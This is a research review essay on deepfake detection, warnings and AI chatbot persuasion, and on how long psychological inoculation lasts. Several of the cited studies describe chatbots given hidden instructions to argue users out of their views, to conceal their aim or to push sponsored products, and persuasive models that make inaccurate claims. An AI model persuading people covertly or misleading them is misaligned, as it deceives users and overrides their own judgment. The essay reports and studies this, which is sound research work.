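One reason may be the generators' training data. The researchers behind the quiz attribute the look of a model's images to its training data and warn against crediting its architecture. The public versions of StyleGAN were trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of ordinary portraits, and Guo and colleagues took their genuine photographs from the same collection. StyleGAN's fakes therefore share the framing and lighting of the real photographs in the test. GPT-5 and SD3.5 can draw almost anything, and their default portraits look more like advertisements. Guo and colleagues also used the generated images without retouching them, whereas a fraudster could remove visible flaws.

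In the University of Florida's recent *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why*, 126 adults aged 18 to 89 rated how real 80 faces looked, half of them AI-generated. They rated the fakes as more real than the photographs, and the bias was stronger among older adults. Natalie Ebner, who led the study, points out that this is worse than guessing. The experiment didn't compare newer generators with older ones, and Dawel and colleagues had already found hyperreal AI faces in 2023, so the effect isn't evidence that AI faces have become harder to spot since then.

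Evidence from video better supports the assumption that fakes get harder to spot, although generators of about the same age differ greatly. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 AI-generated ones, without sound. People recognized 79% of the clips that the LTX model made from a still image, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 made from a text description. They also called 36% of the real clips AI-generated, so they could barely tell Veo 3's clips from real ones. The study used a different model for each technique, with only six clips each, so it can't show whether the technique or the model made the difference.

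Liang and colleagues tested fake videos of wars, disasters and other crises on twenty reviewers, who labeled each video as real, generated or uncertain. Each fake began with a frame from footage of a real event, and the generator produced the rest. The reviewers recognized 68.6% of the fakes from generators that anyone can download and 52.9% of those from commercial ones. They recognized the fewest from Seedance 2.0 (40.7%) and Kling (45.1%).

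People also have difficulty identifying AI video of ordinary scenes. In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026) showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday subjects, some real and some generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, with an average sensitivity (d′) of 0.66. The researchers used a pilot study to help choose the clips, so the AI clips were probably more convincing than these generators' average output.

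### A before-and-after test with voices

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated a 2021 online game in which players hear a voice clip, decide whether it is real or fake, and then learn the answer. The first study had 472 players and 13 voice systems, and the second had 1,768 players and 138 systems.

Accuracy on fake voices hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing flaws and have become more skeptical of all recordings. However, by a rough calculation, d′, a measure of how well people tell real from fake, fell from 1.2 to 0.9. This suggests that people did get worse at telling the two apart, and still caught about as many fakes only because they were quicker to call any recording fake.

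In the second study, players caught only 61.3% of the fake voices from commercial services such as ElevenLabs, but 76.8% of those from flow-matching systems, a fairly recent design. So with voices too, a generator's release date is a weak guide to how hard its fakes are to catch.

The table combines these results. Each study has one "Genuine called fake" figure because all its generators shared the same genuine material. The d′ values are rough calculations from group averages.

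| Study and material | Fakes called fake | Genuine called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim, Imagen 3 portraits on phones | 88% | about 15% | 2.2 |
| Kim and Kim, ChatGPT-4o portraits on phones | 80% | about 15% | 1.9 |
| Liang and colleagues, OmniWeaving crisis videos | 76% | 23% | 1.4 |
| Liang and colleagues, Seedance 2.0 crisis videos | 41% | 23% | 0.5 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, LTX videos | 79% | 36% | 1.2 |
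| Sarfraz and colleagues, Veo 3 videos | 43% | 36% | 0.2 |
| Müller and Choong, all voices in 2021 | 73% | 27% | 1.2 |
| Müller and Choong, all voices in 2026 | 71% | 36% | 0.9 |
| Müller and Choong, commercial voices in 2026 | 61% | 36% | 0.6 |

The voice comparison comes closest to testing how early release affects the public, because voice cloning went from a curiosity to a common tool for phone scams and political robocalls between the two studies. Over that period, sensitivity fell and suspicion rose. If years of exposure to improving fakes had taught the public to keep up with them, sensitivity should have held steady.

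Someone who favors early release could reply that people might have done even worse without the exposure. The extra suspicion kept the share of fakes they caught almost constant, which may be worth the false alarms on the phone. The comparison can't rule this out, because there is no public to compare with that hadn't heard about voice cloning. The two studies also used different recordings, and the genuine ones in 2026 may have been harder to recognize. The players volunteered to try a game about deepfakes, so they may not represent the public in either year.

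Playing the game itself improved people's accuracy, but only for about the first 20 rounds. In 2026, players were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds, compared with 71% for those who had played more than 15.

### When nothing visible gives a fake away

Some fakes may already have no flaws that viewers can detect. From about 16,000 crisis videos, Liang and colleagues picked out 633 fakes that had each been labeled real by all five people who reviewed it. If every clip from a given generator were equally convincing, chance would produce only about 150 of these, so many of the 633 must be more convincing than a typical clip from the same generator. About half came from Seedance 2.0 and Kling, where roughly one clip in eleven fooled all five reviewers. Someone who wants to deceive people can make dozens of clips and post only the best one.

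These videos may still contain flaws that a better-trained reviewer would notice. But suppose a generator leaves no perceptible flaw at all. The two bell curves of fakeness then lie on top of each other and d′ is zero. Whatever threshold viewers choose, they call the same share of fakes and genuine clips fake. If p is the share of clips that are fake and s is the share that a viewer calls fake, accuracy is

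ps + (1 − p)(1 − s)

When there is no visible difference between fake and real clips, training people to look more carefully can't help. If 4% of clips are fake, a viewer who accepts every clip as real is right 96% of the time, while one who calls 30% of clips fake is right only 68% of the time. Suspicion based on appearance lowers accuracy as long as fewer than half the clips are fake.

A viewer can still judge a clip by its source. If fakes are perfect, watching a clip doesn't change the chance that it is fake, which is the share of fakes among clips from that source. If one clip in 1,000 is fake on a site that checks its videos and 300 in 1,000 are on an anonymous account, the viewer should trust a clip from the site much more than one from the account, even if the two look identical.

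Checking the source, looking for independent reports and calling a relative back on a known number would therefore still help if fakes had no artifacts, but advice about teeth, skin and lighting would not. Guo and colleagues accept that visual inspection may not be enough as generators improve. They want platforms to show a verified image next to a suspicious one, which made most fakes easier to spot in their experiment. But if the fake has no flaws, a comparison helps only when the verified image contradicts it, for example by showing a scar that the fake lacks.

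Even source checking can fail if people check only whether the event was real. Liang's fakes start from a real frame of a real event, so someone who searches for the flood or explosion in the video will find that it happened. They need to find out who filmed the clip and whether anyone else recorded what it shows.

An early release could show people that a machine can produce such a clip at all, a lesson that doesn't depend on artifacts. Ebner says many older adults don't know that deepfakes exist, and calls awareness of this kind of deception the first step toward protecting them. But a weak fake is less useful for this than a strong one, because someone who has seen only clumsy fakes knows that they exist but may also conclude that they are easy to recognize.

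Xue and colleagues found some signs of this overconfidence. On average, participants ranked their own ability about 13 percentile points too high. Those who used generative AI more often, or rated their own AI literacy higher, tended to be more overconfident. People who were too certain about individual clips were also more likely to call videos genuine and more willing to share them. These are only associations, and overconfident people may be keener to try new tools. But the results suggest that familiarity with AI can leave people feeling better protected than they are.

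## Does protection carry over to other topics, media and forms of persuasion?

Early fakes can prepare people for AI deception in general only if the lesson still helps when the topic, medium or form of persuasion changes. Someone who has learned to recognize AI-generated faces may next hear a cloned voice on the phone, or talk to a chatbot that is trying to change their mind about housing policy. Applying the lesson to a new topic is a fairly small change, and applying it to a new medium, such as sound, is a larger one. A chatbot that argues openly is even less like the original lesson, because it may not need to fake anything.

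### From one topic to another

In the research that followed McGuire, refuting some objections to a belief also protected people against other objections to it. Later researchers asked whether inoculation on one topic protects attitudes on another, an effect they call cross-protection.

Parker, Ivanov and Compton (2012), in *Inoculation's efficacy with young adults' risky behaviors*, tested whether protection carries over to another topic with 120 participants. Their inoculation message was about pressure to have unprotected sex, but it also helped participants resist pressure to binge-drink. Attitudes toward the two behaviors had a correlation of about 0.53 before the experiment (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so the protection carried over to a closely related topic.

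*Examining the “Blanket of Protection” Conferred by Inoculation* (2016) reports a harder test, in which researchers randomly assigned 118 people to an inoculation or a control group, then attacked their attitudes on three related topics that the inoculation message hadn't covered. On two of the three, inoculated people sensed more threat, argued back more and changed their attitudes less than the control group. Arguing back seemed to account for most of the protection. With roughly 60 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.5 or more, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit on the third topic.

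Evidence of cross-protection applies more to resisting persuasion than to spotting fakes, because a fake video of a politician taking a bribe, for example, contains no argument to rebut.

Lessons about manipulation techniques should carry over to new topics more easily, because a false dichotomy works in much the same way in a post about taxes as in one about schools. But Roozenbeek and colleagues tested each video only on the technique it taught, so their results don't show whether learning about scapegoating helps people notice false dichotomies.

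### From images to voices and video

The detection lessons described so far used the same medium as the tests that followed. Geissler and colleagues taught and tested people on images, for example, and Milička and colleagues used only text. These experiments don't show whether a lesson about images helps people detect a cloned voice.

Protection may not carry over from one medium to another, because artifacts are specific to a medium. Smooth skin and merged fingers have no counterpart in a phone call, and knowing that chatbots overuse the word "testament" won't help someone judge a silent clip of an explosion. A more general impression, such as that AI faces look too perfect, might carry over to voices that sound too even, but this is a guess.

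The skill of spotting deepfakes may be narrow even within one medium. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) made two versions of a deepfake of a woman speaking, one with a British accent and one with an Indian accent. Participants, who all lived in the UK, thought the British-accented version was more likely to be fake. The researchers suggest that people notice oddities more easily in an accent they know well, but the two synthetic voices may also have differed in quality. If familiarity explains the result, practice with one accent might not help much with another, and practice with pictures would probably help even less.

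Checks that don't rely on artifacts, such as calling a relative back, should carry over better because they work whether the suspicious message was a voice message, a video or a text. But people won't think to call back unless they know a voice can be cloned, and they don't learn that from the release of an image generator.

### Videos that influence people who know they are fake

Recognizing a deepfake protects people only if they then disregard it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 673 participants in total, that tested whether people do.

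In the first two experiments, participants watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words. Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 labeled "impossible to say". In the second, some participants first read a general warning, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos", while others read that this particular video was a deepfake. The researchers showed the same warnings to people who watched a genuine recording of an actor reading the same script.

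| Warning before the video | Guilt rating after the deepfake | Guilt rating after the genuine video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group's average was −0.29. A viewer who knows that a confession is fake learns nothing about Carter from it, so the warned viewers' average should have been close to that. It fell a lot but stayed above the control group's.

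Some of them may not have believed the warning, but of the 52 people in the first experiment who read the specific warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake, 54% still cited its content as a reason to think Carter guilty. The corresponding figures in the other two experiments were 45% and 50%. The third experiment used a different story, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat.

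The general warning matters most for the argument about early release, because people would learn roughly the same thing from hearing about a new video generator. The warning did not make people more likely to think the video they watched was fake. It did make them less willing to rely on the video, whether it was the deepfake or the genuine confession. Reliance fell about twice as much for the deepfake, but each group had only about 40 people, so that difference could be due to chance. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings because they may increase cynicism about all video.

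One objection is that Carter doesn't exist, so participants may have treated the experiment as a story in which he really took the bribe, much as film audiences judge a character guilty although an actor played the part. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out.

In two experiments by Spearing and colleagues, each with 1,250 people, participants read statements about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake clearly reduced its influence, but warned viewers still thought the politician was more likely to be guilty than people who saw no video did.

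In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Even together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the effect the video had when the witness was introduced as a doctor and viewers got no warning. Spearing and colleagues think people who disregard the accusation still need to explain who was driving, so they fall back on the only name they have. This scenario was fictional too, and in a real case other evidence might suggest who the driver was.

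Deepfakes may also change how people feel about someone without changing what they believe. PsyPost reports on a study in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to think deepfakes of politicians were real but did not repair the damage to the politicians' reputations. Media literacy warnings had almost no effect. The bad feelings had largely faded by the end of the week.

### Chatbots that argue openly

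*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after a model argued for it. The conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

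The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Opinions moved by 10.6 points when the researchers told models to use facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 points when they told models only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Changes that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to have been a side effect, because telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive.

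The skills that help people notice a deepfake offer little protection against AI persuasion in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), AI systems moved opinions further than professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Participants could barely tell when a partner was misleading them. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had "lied or made things up". To detect inaccuracy better, a participant would have to check dozens of claims within a few minutes.

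However, researchers paid these participants to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few people do for long by choice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an AI assistant and paid 3,160 Americans to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

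Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on the $1,500-a-month version of the policy, these effects would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The hidden arguments failed mostly because there were few opportunities to make them. Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic because it fits into many conversations, and they added economic news and suggested questions to the app. Even so, 40% of the users never had a conversation that mentioned the topic.

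Hidden persuasion worked better when the user was already discussing the subject. In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to talk to the assistant about social media, and a version told to present it positively moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. A slanted chatbot is therefore most dangerous on topics that users raise themselves.

### Why labeling the AI changes so little

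Telling people that a machine wrote an argument did little or nothing to protect them from its influence in one experiment, which suggests that they did not distrust it for coming from a machine. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favor of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, and the data rule out a difference of more than about two points either way.

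Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. Without a label, only 31% thought that AI had written the message. Most readers therefore learned something new from the label, but it still made no measurable difference.

Other studies have found that people rate AI's work lower. A survey of the field, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI instead of a human. But people can still be swayed by an argument they call unpersuasive, and Gallegos and colleagues measured whether opinions changed. They did find that older readers responded about three points less to the AI label than to the human one.

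Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran a similar test with live conversations, just before an EU rule took effect that requires chatbots to tell users they are AI. They assigned 1,500 British adults to three groups that all talked with the same persuasive chatbot. Opinions moved by 12.6 points in the group that saw no label and by 13.1 in the group that saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. The third group saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, and their opinions moved by only 6.3 points. In all three groups, 98% or 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI.

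These results make sense because detection protects people when the deception depends on a mistake about the source, but does little when they know the source and still find the argument convincing. A cloned voice asking for money works only because the listener thinks it belongs to their daughter. Once they know it doesn't, the request no longer persuades them. An argument for rent control, however, rests on facts and reasons that are equally good or bad no matter who states them.

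Probability theory gives a more exact version of this. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

A genuine recording of an official taking a bribe has a very high likelihood ratio, because such a recording would hardly ever exist if the official were innocent. Anyone can make a deepfake of the same scene whether or not the official is guilty, so its ratio is about 1 and it should not change the viewer's opinion. Warned viewers in Clark and Lewandowsky's study came closer to disregarding the deepfake, but it still influenced them.

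The strength of an argument as evidence depends on how accurate its facts are and how the speaker chose them. An AI label gives no information about either, but disclosing the chatbot's instructions shows how it chose its facts. If it would have found ten supporting facts for whichever side it was told to defend, its ten facts for one side are much weaker evidence. People who learn this have good reason to discount the list, even if every item is true.

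### Warnings about motive

Operators may not honestly disclose their chatbots' instructions, so a warning that doesn't rely on this disclosure would be more useful. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a persuasive chatbot, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that language models can have motives beyond providing accurate information, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

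The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% on average. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the chatbot would argue for gave no significant extra protection. People could apparently apply a general lesson about motives to a particular conversation.

The 48% figure is an average of percentages, which makes the protection look somewhat larger than it does when measured in points. On a 100-point scale, people without a warning moved by about 8 points on average, and the warning reduced this by about 2 points. The benefit may have been proportionally smaller where the chatbot was most persuasive, although Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation between topics.

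Warnings alone barely helped people detect deepfakes, but they do help with chatbots, probably because resisting a one-sided argument takes less skill. People only have to give the argument less weight, and a warning may be reason enough to do so. To detect a deepfake, they still have to find the flaw, even if they know that the clip might be fake.

The warning wasn't full psychological inoculation, since it included no weakened example or refutation. Every chatbot in the trial was also trying to persuade, so the trial didn't test whether warned people would discount a balanced chatbot too. Orchinik and Rand name this as a question for later research. Warned people's general trust in AI didn't fall significantly, which is mildly reassuring.

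Knowing that a chatbot is trying to sell something doesn't always protect people from its persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular ebook readers choose a book to keep from a catalog in which a random fifth of the books were designated as sponsored. When a chatbot only listed the sponsored books first, 26.8% of participants chose one, compared with 61.2% when it actively recommended them. Another group was warned that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them, and 55.5% still chose a sponsored book.

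The small drop could be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the data also rule out a benefit as large as the halving that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found. Active persuasion raised the share who chose a sponsored book by about 34 percentage points, so halving that effect would have meant a drop of about 17 points. The largest drop compatible with the results is about 12 or 13 points.

Shoppers may have had less reason to resist. In the political experiments, the chatbot usually argued against an opinion the participant already held. Someone choosing a free ebook has no position to defend and loses little by taking the recommended one, which may be good anyway. When Salvi and colleagues later revealed which books were sponsored and offered participants a dollar instead, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points. Many people also seem to have ignored the labels,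 since most of those shown them still failed to identify the promoted books correctly afterward.

### A habit of asking who wants what

The best argument for broad protection is that people learn something more general than how to spot artifacts. After seeing enough fakes, they might start to ask who made something and what that person wants from them. Those questions would help with a deepfake, a phone call from a supposed grandson, and a chatbot that promotes a political agenda.

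Some of the evidence fits the idea that protection carries over. Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as a specific one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that disclosing the chatbot's aim reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues they used, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on the topic. In the cross-protection experiments, people who had practiced arguing back on one subject also argued back on others.

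But these results come from telling people about motives, and they suggest that people weren't questioning motives on their own. All of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants, including those who saw no label, read that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, and almost all of them knew that they were talking to an AI. They therefore had enough information to question the chatbot's motives, and this was in July 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Opinions still moved by about 13 points unless the researchers spelled out the chatbot's aim. The 13 points aren't typical, because the researchers deliberately picked issues on which people were easy to persuade. But if participants had already been in the habit of questioning motives, the disclosure should have had a smaller effect.

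Using a chatbot may even make people less wary of it. During the four weeks before Velez and colleagues introduced the hidden arguments, participants' average trust in the assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. It is reasonable to trust a helpful tool more, but that doesn't prepare people for a version with different instructions.

Seeing deepfakes mainly teaches people to ask whether something is real. Asking that doesn't protect them from persuasion by a chatbot that openly says it is an AI. A feed full of joke videos also gives them little practice in thinking about motives, because most of the people posting them only want a laugh.

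To test whether protection carries over, researchers could give one group a lesson about deepfakes, another a lesson about motives and a third no lesson, then have each person talk to either a persuasive chatbot or a balanced one. By including the balanced chatbot, they could tell whether people had become more discerning or just less receptive to any chatbot.

That matters because persuasive chatbots can also do good. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who learned the chatbot's aim found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. A health agency that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might face the same reaction, while a campaign that hid its purpose would avoid it.

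## How long does the protection last?

Most of the experiments described so far tested people within minutes of teaching them, while OpenAI released successive generations of its models months apart. The few studies with longer delays had mixed results. In some, most of the effect was gone within two weeks, but in others it was about as strong after five months as at the start.

### Text, games and videos over a month

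The most systematic evidence comes from *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025), which reports five preregistered experiments with 11,759 Americans. One experiment used a text, one used a game and three used a video.

In the text experiment, people read a misleading petition suggesting that climate scientists disagree about whether humans are causing global warming. They then estimated the percentage of climate scientists who think humans are causing it (the correct answer is 97%). The average estimate fell from 84% to 80% among unprepared readers, but rose from 85% to 92% among those who had just read an inoculation message. A refutation alone should only have prevented the fall, so the rise probably came from the other part of the message, which stated the scientific consensus. Some of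 the lasting effect may therefore have come from people remembering the consensus figure.

Players of the game, Bad News, rated the reliability of misleading posts. The main analysis left out genuine news, so it doesn't show whether players got better at spotting misleading posts or just became more suspicious of everything. The video was the one about emotional language from the YouTube campaign, and a 30-second cut worked as well as the full version. Viewers rated how manipulative ten posts were, and the researchers scored how well viewers distinguished manipulative posts from neutral ones.

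The table shows the effects as Cohen's d. The boosters came eight or nine days after the first lesson.

| Lesson | Same day | 8 or 9 days later | 29 days later | 29 days later, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24* | not significant | not significant |
| Video (fifth experiment) | 0.30 | not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

\* Not statistically significant.

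The text lost about half its effect in eight days and then faded more slowly, which is how people generally forget. After 29 days, 0.28 remained, whereas less than 0.1 would have remained at the initial rate. The 0.28 is uncertain, because in the researchers' Bayesian analysis the data were only about twice as likely if some effect remained as if none did.

The game's effect faded faster, but it may not have disappeared. Only about 135 people per group finished the experiment, instead of the planned 220, and the true effect after nine days could have been anywhere from zero to about 0.5.

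How long the video's effect lasts seems to depend on whether viewers are tested right after watching. Maertens and colleagues write in the abstract that the effect can last a month, but in the discussion that it lost significance within two weeks without a booster. In the third experiment, each viewer took the test only once, either straight after the video or two weeks later. In the fifth, everyone took it straight after the video and again a month later, and 78% of the effect remained. The researchers concluded that the first test had worked as a booster.

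Some of the same researchers had found this pattern before. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021) reported in *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* that the effect of Bad News lasted at least three months among people they tested regularly. In a second experiment without regular testing, the effect was no longer significant after two months. A further experiment suggested that players hadn't simply memorized their answers. A systematic review, *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation*, also found that effects did not last well without repetition or regular testing, but the review relied heavily on this study.

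After a month, the 2025 text and game experiments had lost nearly half their participants, and the fifth experiment had lost 60%. The losses were similar across groups, so they probably didn't create the effects, but people who come back for a third survey may remember more than those who don't. People who completed the fifth experiment were 53 on average, compared with 46 in the other two video experiments, which used the same survey company and the same kind of population quotas. Older people were therefore probably more likely to stay.

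### Why memory seems to matter more than threat

McGuire thought that a sense of threat motivates people to build up their defenses. Maertens and colleagues propose a memory-motivation model, in which motivation matters mainly because motivated people learn the lesson better. In their model, how long people stay protected depends on how much of the lesson they remember.

To test this, the researchers gave participants a 12-point quiz on the lesson and asked how motivated they were to resist misinformation. Memory consistently predicted resistance better than motivation did. In the game experiment, motivation had no significant direct effect, although motivated players remembered more. But attentive people may both remember a lesson and judge posts well, so the correlation doesn't prove that memory caused the resistance.

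The boosters are a better test because the researchers assigned them at random. In the fifth experiment, some people who had seen the inoculation video saw it again nine days later. Others saw a threat booster, which had emotional music and warnings about manipulation but didn't explain the technique, or a memory booster, which explained the technique again without the music and warnings. The rest saw an unrelated video.

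| Second video | Extra points on the memory quiz | Effect on judging posts after 29 days (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated video | – | 0.23 |
| Threat booster | 0.20* | 0.26 |
| Same lesson again | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Memory booster | 0.54 | 0.44 |

\* Not statistically significant.

The threat booster added almost nothing. But it didn't make people more motivated, so the experiment can't show what a real increase would have done.

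Boosters improve memory fairly reliably, but they don't always improve resistance. The memory booster nearly doubled the remaining effect. The repeated lesson improved memory at least as much but hardly changed how well people judged posts, perhaps because viewers who recognized the clip remembered its examples without thinking about the technique again. The game booster also improved memory but had no significant effect on judgment. In the text experiment, the gap between one lesson and two could be due to chance.

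*Nature Communications* published the peer review file for *Psychological Booster Shots*. One reviewer thought it unfair to keep comparing inoculation to vaccination when some effects were so small after a month, and objected to calling a month "long-term". The researchers replied that memory research uses the term for anything beyond a few seconds, but added a caution that psychological inoculation generally protects less than a vaccine and wears off sooner. Another reviewer pointed out that recognizing manipulative language isn't the same as detecting misinformation.

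John Banas, the third reviewer and a co-author of the 2010 meta-analysis, doubted that the threat booster was ever going to work, because it gave viewers no content to process. The researchers agreed with him. Banas still called the paper perhaps the best inoculation study he had read.

### Five months on Instagram

*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) found a much longer-lasting effect in a field study. In February 2025, the researchers showed 375,597 Instagram users aged 18 to 34 in the UK a 19-second ad warning about emotional manipulation. The ad gave an invented headline as an example, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". Google's Jigsaw unit paid for the campaign.

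Between one and ten days later, some users saw a quiz that asked whether a made-up headline was an example of fearmongering or a false dilemma. Of those who had watched the ad, 59.6% correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2% of a control group. In July, the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%, so the gap had gone from 21 points to 22.

Only 806 people answered the first quiz, 403 in each group. The researchers chose the control group by birth month, which is almost as good as assigning people at random. But they quizzed only treated users who had watched at least half of the ad, about 12% of the people it reached. They couldn't select control users the same way, so they compared people who had chosen to watch an ad about manipulation with young Instagram users in general.

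Treated users answered the quiz about two and a half times as often as control users and were about three times as likely to click on a link to learn more. Van der Linden and colleagues treat the clicks as a sign that the ad made people seek information, but people who watch such an ad may already have been more curious.

Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the YouTube campaign also compared people who had chosen to watch with people who hadn't seen the video, and the gap there was only about five points. But if the ad improved recognition by 21 points among the 12% who watched half of it, and did nothing for everyone else, the average gain across all the users it reached would be only about 2.6 points.

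One question with two answer choices can't show much about resilience. The control group did worse than chance, so the wrong label must have looked attractive. As in the YouTube test, people could choose correctly just because the answer reminded them of the ad, and without a neutral item, the test couldn't measure false alarms.

The July quiz is even harder to interpret. It had 244 answers from the treated group and 432 from the control group. Van der Linden and colleagues couldn't tell whether any came from the same people, but thought it unlikely. Both groups scored about six points higher than in February. People don't usually remember an ad better after five months, so the rise could be chance, or the July quiz may have attracted different users, perhaps more motivated ones, as the researchers suggest.

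### Five months after a lesson about faces

The follow-up by Guo and colleagues is more relevant to deepfakes, because it tested whether people could still tell AI-generated faces from photographs. Five months after the lesson, 342 of the 524 participants retook the test they had taken straight after it. Across 20 combinations of generator, lesson type and test format, changes in average accuracy ranged from −7.3 to +6.4 points, and no decline was statistically significant.

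The test could have missed a real loss. Each comparison included about 34 people, who answered ten questions each, and the researchers used a stricter standard of significance because they made so many comparisons. By a rough calculation, many of the groups could have lost around ten points without the test detecting it, which is more than most groups had gained from the general lesson.

The two largest changes look like partial forgetting. After the general lesson, accuracy on StyleGAN2 pairs rose from 62% to about 76%, but five months later it was down to 69%. The same lesson lowered accuracy on single SD3.5 faces from 88% to about 80%, and five months later it was back up to 86%. Both groups moved back toward where they had started, although either change could be chance.

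The repeated test also used the same images, which some people may have recognized. Guo and colleagues therefore added 20 new images, and accuracy on those was broadly similar. But they hadn't matched the new images to the old ones for difficulty, so the comparison can't show exactly how much skill people kept. The researchers note that the people who returned may also have differed from those who dropped out.

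A larger problem is that the follow-up had no untrained group. AI-generated portraits were common during the five months before it, so people who never took the lesson might have improved too. If so, the participants' performance at follow-up could partly reflect everyday learning rather than memory of the lesson.

### Why the results disagree

One possible reason is that learning to see something differs from remembering an argument. Once people have noticed the waxy skin of an AI portrait, they may keep noticing it even after forgetting the lesson. Consistent with this, people who took the specific lesson became less confident over the five months, from 3.67 to 3.41 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy held up.

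But visual lessons can fade quickly too. In the main experiment by Geissler and colleagues, no lesson about flaws in images had a significant effect after two weeks, although the illustrated tips still helped in the repeat study. The face lessons in Guo's experiment included practice questions with explained answers, which may have helped the skill last longer than reading tips did.

The studies also measured different things. Choosing a label for a frightening headline is easier than keeping a belief after reading a persuasive petition. In the earlier video experiments, people improved most at recognizing a technique and least at deciding what to share. So even if people can still recognize a technique months later, their behavior may not stay protected for as long.

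Practice is probably a bigger part of the explanation. Guo's participants answered 20 test questions right after their lesson, and everyone in the fifth Maertens experiment also took an immediate test. The game's effect lasted with regular testing and faded without it. Practice doesn't explain everything, because Geissler's participants also took an immediate test, and the climate text still had some effect after a month on people who had taken no earlier test. But where researchers varied the amount of testing, effects lasted longer with more of it.

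A short lesson that people encounter once and never use probably loses much of its benefit within a few weeks. Five months of protection is plausible for a visual skill that people have practiced, but a study with an untrained comparison group needs to confirm this.

### Do everyday fakes work as boosters?

If taking a test can refresh a lesson, seeing fakes in everyday life might do so too. Someone who has learned about deepfakes and keeps coming across suspicious clips has many chances to practice. This is a better argument for early release than the idea that people learn from exposure alone, because it only assumes that exposure maintains a skill they have already been taught.

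However, study participants have to judge every post, while people scrolling through a feed may never wonder whether a clip is real, and so get no practice. Those who do wonder usually get no feedback, so they could end up practicing a bad rule. Practice also has to build on an earlier lesson, since judging images without one didn't help the control group in the experiment by Geissler and colleagues.

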